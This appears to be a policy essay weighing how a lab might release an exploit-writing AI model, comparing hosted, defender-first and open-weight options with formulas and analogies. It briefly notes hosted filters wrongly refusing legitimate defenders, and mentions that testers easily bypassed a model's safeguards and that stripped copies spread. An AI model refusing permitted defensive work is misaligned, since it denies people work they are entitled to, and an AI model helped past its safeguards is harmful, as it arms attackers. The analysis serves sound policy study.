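A lab deciding whether to release a new model has to compare it with the models people can already download. Suppose the new model finds software flaws and writes working exploits better than anything the public can use. No study has tested what would happen if the lab released it. Two recent mathematical models show which facts the answer depends on, and the evidence from guns, car trackers and exploit code can supply some of them.

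### Four ways to release the model

The lab could offer hosted access, keeping the model on its own computers so that it can still refuse requests or withdraw the model. But its filters would turn away some defenders, as other companies' filters turned away Hugging Face's staff. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) explains that this happens when a filter checks only the submitted code and not who sent it. Hosted access can also end at short notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that countries are coming to rely on the best AI models for their cyber defence, although a supplier or a foreign government can cut them off.

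The lab could instead choose a defender-first release, which is how Project Glasswing began. In the version Commey models, the lab publishes the weights when the defenders' head start ends. Anthropic, by contrast, has widened hosted access in steps.

The lab could also publish the weights immediately, after training the model to refuse harmful requests. Commey assumes that such safeguards deter 62% of misuse by casual attackers and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%. The 62% looks optimistic, given how easily testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards and how easily one skilled user can share a copy with the safeguards removed. *Beyond the Binary* adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further.

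Publishing the weights without safeguards would let defenders use the model without refusals, but it would do the same for casual attackers. If a developer releases the weights with safeguards but copies without them appear within days, the two kinds of open release soon have much the same effect.

### What a release adds for each group

Commey treats withholding a model as a delay. Even if the lab keeps its model back, attackers and defenders may get something as good by stealing it, building their own or downloading a rival's. Suppose that the members of a group find such a substitute at random times, at a yearly rate $L$. After $t$ years, a share $e^{-Lt}$ of them still lack one. A release gives the capability to all of them, so what it adds by that date is

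$$\text{gain} = q\,e^{-Lt}$$

where $q$ is how useful the model is to that group. Commey chose some illustrative rates. With $q = 1$ for everyone, they give these gains after six months ($t = 0.5$):

| Group | Yearly rate $L$ | Average wait without the release | Gain from the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | About 13 months | 0.62 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | About 17 months | 0.70 |
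| Casual attackers | Near 0 | They never find a substitute | 1.0 |

Defenders gain more from the release than skilled attackers because, without it, they would have waited longer for the capability. This comparison quantifies the claim that attackers will get the capability anyway. If a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in skilled attackers' hands, the release has a net benefit of 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08.

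That margin is small, and casual attackers gain a full unit. The benefit disappears if the harm they do with that unit has a weight of 0.08, about a twelfth of the harm skilled attackers would do with the same amount. The weight covers casual attackers as a group, so a large crowd could reach it even if each person did little damage. The lab has not yet counted any harm from being unable to recall the weights.

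The margin also depends on treating the model as equally useful to everyone. In Commey's baseline, $q$ is 1.10 for skilled attackers and 0.95 for defenders. The gains are then 0.68 for skilled attackers and 0.67 for defenders, so the release slightly favours attackers even without counting the casual ones.

Commey assumes the rates, but AISI's July tests provide a measurement to use instead. In those tests, the leading open models matched closed models that were 4 to 7 months older. The midpoint is 5.5 months, and an average wait of that length means a yearly rate of 12/5.5, or about 2.2. Anyone can download an open model, so the same rate applies to defenders, skilled attackers and casual attackers. Each group then gains $e^{-1.1}$, or 0.33.

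When the rates are equal, it no longer matters who would have found a substitute faster. The release helps only if defenders prevent more harm with the model than skilled and casual attackers together cause with it. The evidence so far gives little reason to assume they will. The AI systems that Heldt and colleagues tested often struggled to repair flaws they could exploit, and open-source maintainers have repaired only a small share of the flaws Mythos found.

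The stakes are also lower if an equally good open model will arrive within months. The release then adds a third of a unit for each group instead of two-thirds or more, and the lab is bringing forward a permanent change rather than causing one by itself. This argument is reasonable for a single lab, but not for a government judging a whole series of releases.

A rival's open model reaches everyone on the same day, but the rate of 2.2 assumes random waits, which leave a third of people without a substitute after six months. If the rival's model came out exactly 5.5 months from now, the release being considered would add a full unit until then and nothing afterwards. The wait could also be longer for an unusually strong model, such as Mythos Preview.

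The formula also assumes that people can use a released model as soon as it comes out. Publishing the weights helps defenders who lag because they lack access, but not those who lag because they lack staff or computers. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which few hospitals own. When Commey allowed each side time to start using a released model, immediate release with safeguards beat a defender-first release only where defenders were quicker than skilled attackers.

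Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. They include the time skilled attackers need to find a substitute, the number of people who would become attackers only if a model were publicly released, and how often hosted filters block legitimate defenders. A lab can estimate some of these before deciding whether to release a model. For instance, it can check its own logs to see which requests its filters refuse.

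### How much a head start buys

A head start helps only if defenders finish putting protection in place before attackers have an equally good model and before the lab releases its own. If defenders do this at a yearly rate $m$, skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate $L$, and the head start lasts $w$ years, Commey gives the chance of success as

$$\frac{m}{m+L}\left(1 - e^{-(m+L)w}\right)$$

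The fraction is the chance that a defender would win the race with no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that somebody wins before the head start ends.

Commey's baseline for $m$ is 2.5, an average of about five months from receiving the model to having protection in place. Patching records suggest other values. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, take 63 days as the software industry's average time to fix a flaw, which makes $m$ about 5.8. In the Kenna and Cyentia data, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products and about 900 days in Linux and SAP, which gives rates of about 11.5 and 0.28. With a head start of six months, the chances are:

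| Defender | $m$ | Chance if $L$ = 0.95 | Chance if $L$ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches like users of Google and Microsoft products | 11.5 | 92% | 84% |
| Patches at the industry average | 5.8 | 83% | 71% |
| Commey's baseline | 2.5 | 60% | 48% |
| Patches like users of Linux and SAP | 0.28 | 10% | 8% |

The same head start therefore helps some defenders a great deal and others hardly at all. Lengthening it would barely help the slowest defenders. With $L$ at 2.2, they would succeed only 11% of the time even if the lab never released the model, because attackers would get an equivalent elsewhere.

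All these figures except Commey's baseline make the head start look more useful than it is, because patching records cover only the last stage. Before that, someone has to run the model, check its findings and write the patch.

Landolt and colleagues have built a rival model whose results support a defender-first release more strongly. In this model, an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Each side's chance of completing its current step in a given week depends on the AI model it has. A step with a 25% weekly chance takes four weeks on average.

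At the rates Landolt and colleagues use for Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks to get a working exploit and a defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. An attacker who has only the older Opus 4.6 needs almost 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos ships first. Giving both sides a better model speeds up both, but the defender still has more steps to complete. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides successively better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders were barely better off. Giving Mythos to defenders alone cut attacks by about a quarter.

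Landolt and colleagues' result contrasts with Garfinkel and Dafoe's, in which better tools for everyone eventually help the defender. The results differ because Landolt and colleagues assume that defenders must work through the repair and then wait for users to install it. That assumption is more realistic for software that people patch by hand.

In simulations by Landolt and colleagues, defender-first release came out best 80% to 95% of the time. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the best head start was 168 days with two flaws to fix and 84 days with one. But the weekly rates behind these results are guesses that GPT-5.1 made from benchmark scores while playing five expert personas. Nobody has measured the harm from delay, which Landolt and colleagues set at 5% of the damage that one fully exposed flaw does in a week. Their simulations also leave out the possibility that attackers get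 an equivalent model from another lab during the head start. In AISI's tests, open models caught up in roughly 168 days, so many attackers would have one before the head start ended.

Commey's model does let attackers find substitutes, and its results are less clear. Under the baseline assumptions, a defender-first release narrowly beats open weights with safeguards, and both beat hosted access. But the best head start for defenders in that case is 1.7 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed and much longer than closed models' recent lead over open ones. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards did best in 44%, a defender-first release in 31%, hosted access in 18% and open weights without safeguards in 7%. Commey notes that these shares are not probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, hosted access did best in 32%.

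### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that people debating attackers and defenders usually picture a company like Google, which invests in security and reacts quickly. They call most other firms "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. Some firms install updates automatically without having a policy, so the 32% may understate how many update quickly.

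Many such firms have escaped attack because they were not worth a skilled criminal's time. Suppose a break-in attempt costs a criminal $500 in labour and succeeds one time in 20. Each success then has to bring in $10,000 for the criminal to break even. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $50, each success has to bring in only $1,000, and the criminal can go after dentists and small charities. Murphy and Stone expect firms to increase their spending on defence mostly after an attack has hurt them.

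Open weights can make these firms easier to attack without improving their defences, since the firms have nobody to run the model. They benefit from a head start for large software companies only through updates, which they are slow to install. Protection that needs no effort on their part, such as automatic updates or security managed by their suppliers, helps them most. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, would put government money and guidance first into critical systems, such as hospitals and water, and into widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it.

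Software flaws are also only one way into a system. In Verizon's 2025 figures, cited in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, intruders first got in through a software flaw in 20% of breaches, through misused passwords and other credentials in 22%, and through fraudulent emails in 16%. Perfect patching would leave the other two routes open, and the lab's model may also help criminals write the emails.

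### The case for differential access, and the objections

Differential access means deliberately giving defenders more of a capability than attackers can get, or giving it to them sooner. A lab might publish a weak model for anyone to use, offer a stronger one to vetted security teams, and let only a few organisations use one that could cause great damage. A defender-first release is the kind that gives defenders access sooner.

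Supporters of giving defenders early access can cite the software evidence. Patches and exploits spread at different speeds, so the order of release matters. Defenders with early access to Mythos found and published many more flaws, with no visible rise in attacks. Mythos also had a large lead over public models. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57 on an American government test of exploit writing, while the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 38 and 41.

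One objection is that somebody has to choose the defenders. Anthropic's first partners were big American companies. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA, the US government's civilian cyberdefence agency, got full access about two months after the launch. A company choosing by itself will tend to pick organisations it already knows, and a small water company abroad is unlikely to be one of them.

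Companies also profit from restriction. Commey points out that a lab keeps its subscriptions and its customers' dependence whether or not the delay protects anyone, so it may restrict more than is good for society. A company may also release too openly, because open release can win it users and undercut its rivals while misuse harms other people.

Defenders who rely on one provider are vulnerable if it changes its policies or filters. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that they cannot safely let a few companies control the cost of their tools, access to them or the ability to inspect them. Commey suggests two remedies. Emergency responders could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines, or a provider could lift its filters for a named responder working on a particular incident and review the logs afterwards. Only the first would keep sensitive evidence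 on the victim's own servers.

Rescorla's more basic objection is that skilled criminals can already use good open models, so restricting them is impractical. He expects attackers to find many of the same flaws as defenders and to use them before patches arrive, and he discounts Mozilla's success with Firefox because Mozilla had Mythos early. But that early access supports giving defenders a head start, since Mozilla made its repairs while attackers lacked the model. His argument is strong against trying to withdraw models that are already public, but weaker against a lab holding back a better one for six months.

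For the lab in the example, the best-supported plan is to start with hosted access for vetted defenders. These should include organisations that maintain software for others, because one repair there protects many people who never use the model. The lab should also tie the length of the defenders' head start to results. Commey proposes milestones such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered. Without milestones, the head start can end up protecting only a few firms.

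Once open models of similar ability exist, the lab's release adds little for attackers, and the benefits of letting people inspect and adapt the model matter more. Holding the weights until then delays legitimate users' access by some months. Publishing early cannot be undone, so the lab should need stronger evidence for it than for waiting. The case for publishing early would be stronger if defenders without access were suffering attacks that they could stop with the model, or if skilled attackers already had an equivalent and casual attackers could do little with the lab's model.

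### Which findings carry over

An open-weight model that finds flaws can be used to attack or defend, can be copied freely, and cannot be recalled. The earlier cases share some of these properties.

| Case | Can it attack as well as defend? | Does it copy freely? | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | Yes | No | Partly |
| Car trackers and immobilisers | Defends only | No | There is little need to |
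| Published exploit code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surplus police equipment | Yes, but only police receive it | No | Yes, as in 2015 |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Mythos Preview, hosted by Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open-weight model | Yes | Yes | No |

Exploit code is the closest match to a released AI model, and its main lesson carries over. Attackers can use either one immediately, while owners of vulnerable systems have to wait for a patch and then install it. But a piece of exploit code attacks one flaw and loses most of its usefulness when owners patch, whereas a model can go on to the next flaw and can also write patches. Early exploit code did not make owners patch sooner, and releasing a model probably won't either, because the delay lies with the owners. A model could well help the companies that write the patches work faster.

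Hidden car trackers also protected cars without one. Similarly, when a defender uses a model to repair a widely used piece of open-source software, every program that contains it becomes safer after an update. But immobilisers in new Dutch cars pushed some thieves towards older cars, and attackers may likewise turn to organisations that are slow to patch as other targets become harder to break into. Trackers were also useless to thieves, so the evidence on them can't be used to estimate the harm from attackers using a model. The closest thing to a tracker in AI is a service that scans a customer's code and returns only the findings, as Anthropic's does, and even those findings would help an attacker who stole them.

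The research on carrying guns is useful mainly as a caution about deterrence. Violent crime appears to have risen under right-to-carry laws, which supporters expected to deter attackers. Hacking offers less room for deterrence than street robbery does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews propositions about cyber conflict, including that attackers are hard to deter and that a failed attack does not discourage them. The estimated size of the rise in violent crime doesn't carry over to AI models, because each gun arms one person at a time, while a model can run thousands of attacks at once.

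In a defender-first release, thieves could steal the AI model's weights from the chosen defenders, just as they stole guns from permit holders, and a thief who copied the weights would have them for good. Commey's model leaves out leaks of this kind. Hosting the AI model for the partners, as Anthropic does, lowers the risk because the partners never hold the weights.

The studies of surplus police equipment are little help in predicting the effects of releasing a model, since criminals did not receive any of the equipment and the studies could not find a clear effect. They do show that researchers depend heavily on good records and can learn a lot from a recall. A lab that publishes weights has no list of who holds them and cannot recall them, so it should collect baseline figures on attacks and patching before the release.

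Nuclear deterrence depends on a small number of owners who can identify an attacker and strike back. A few governments with strong hacking units may come close to meeting these conditions, but criminals hiding behind rented servers do not. Waltz's argument for more nuclear states therefore does not support giving everyone an AI model that can hack.

Commey adds a case from the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones let a smaller army watch and strike a larger one. That advantage shrank once both sides had drones, and cheap attacks then forced expensive countermeasures. Drones need factories, operators and spare parts. Model weights need much less, so an early advantage from an open model could fade faster.

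Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the natural advantage in hacking and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI might change each. Some of the defenders' advantages, such as being able to watch their own networks, may grow, but attackers still choose the target and the moment. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI favors attackers or defenders. A lab could therefore find that its model helps banks against ransomware gangs but leaves town councils worse off.

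The lab's decision also covers more than software, because publishing the weights releases all of the model's abilities together. A model that can find software flaws may also have knowledge of biology and the ability to write convincing frauds. Defenders have no quick patch for a new biological virus, so even strong evidence that the release would make software safer could not justify it alone. The lab would have to test the other abilities separately, using copies of the model that its staff had deliberately retrained for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It could also remove dangerous material from the training data, but Moonshot's model kept most of its new hacking ability after such filtering, so the lab should measure what remains.
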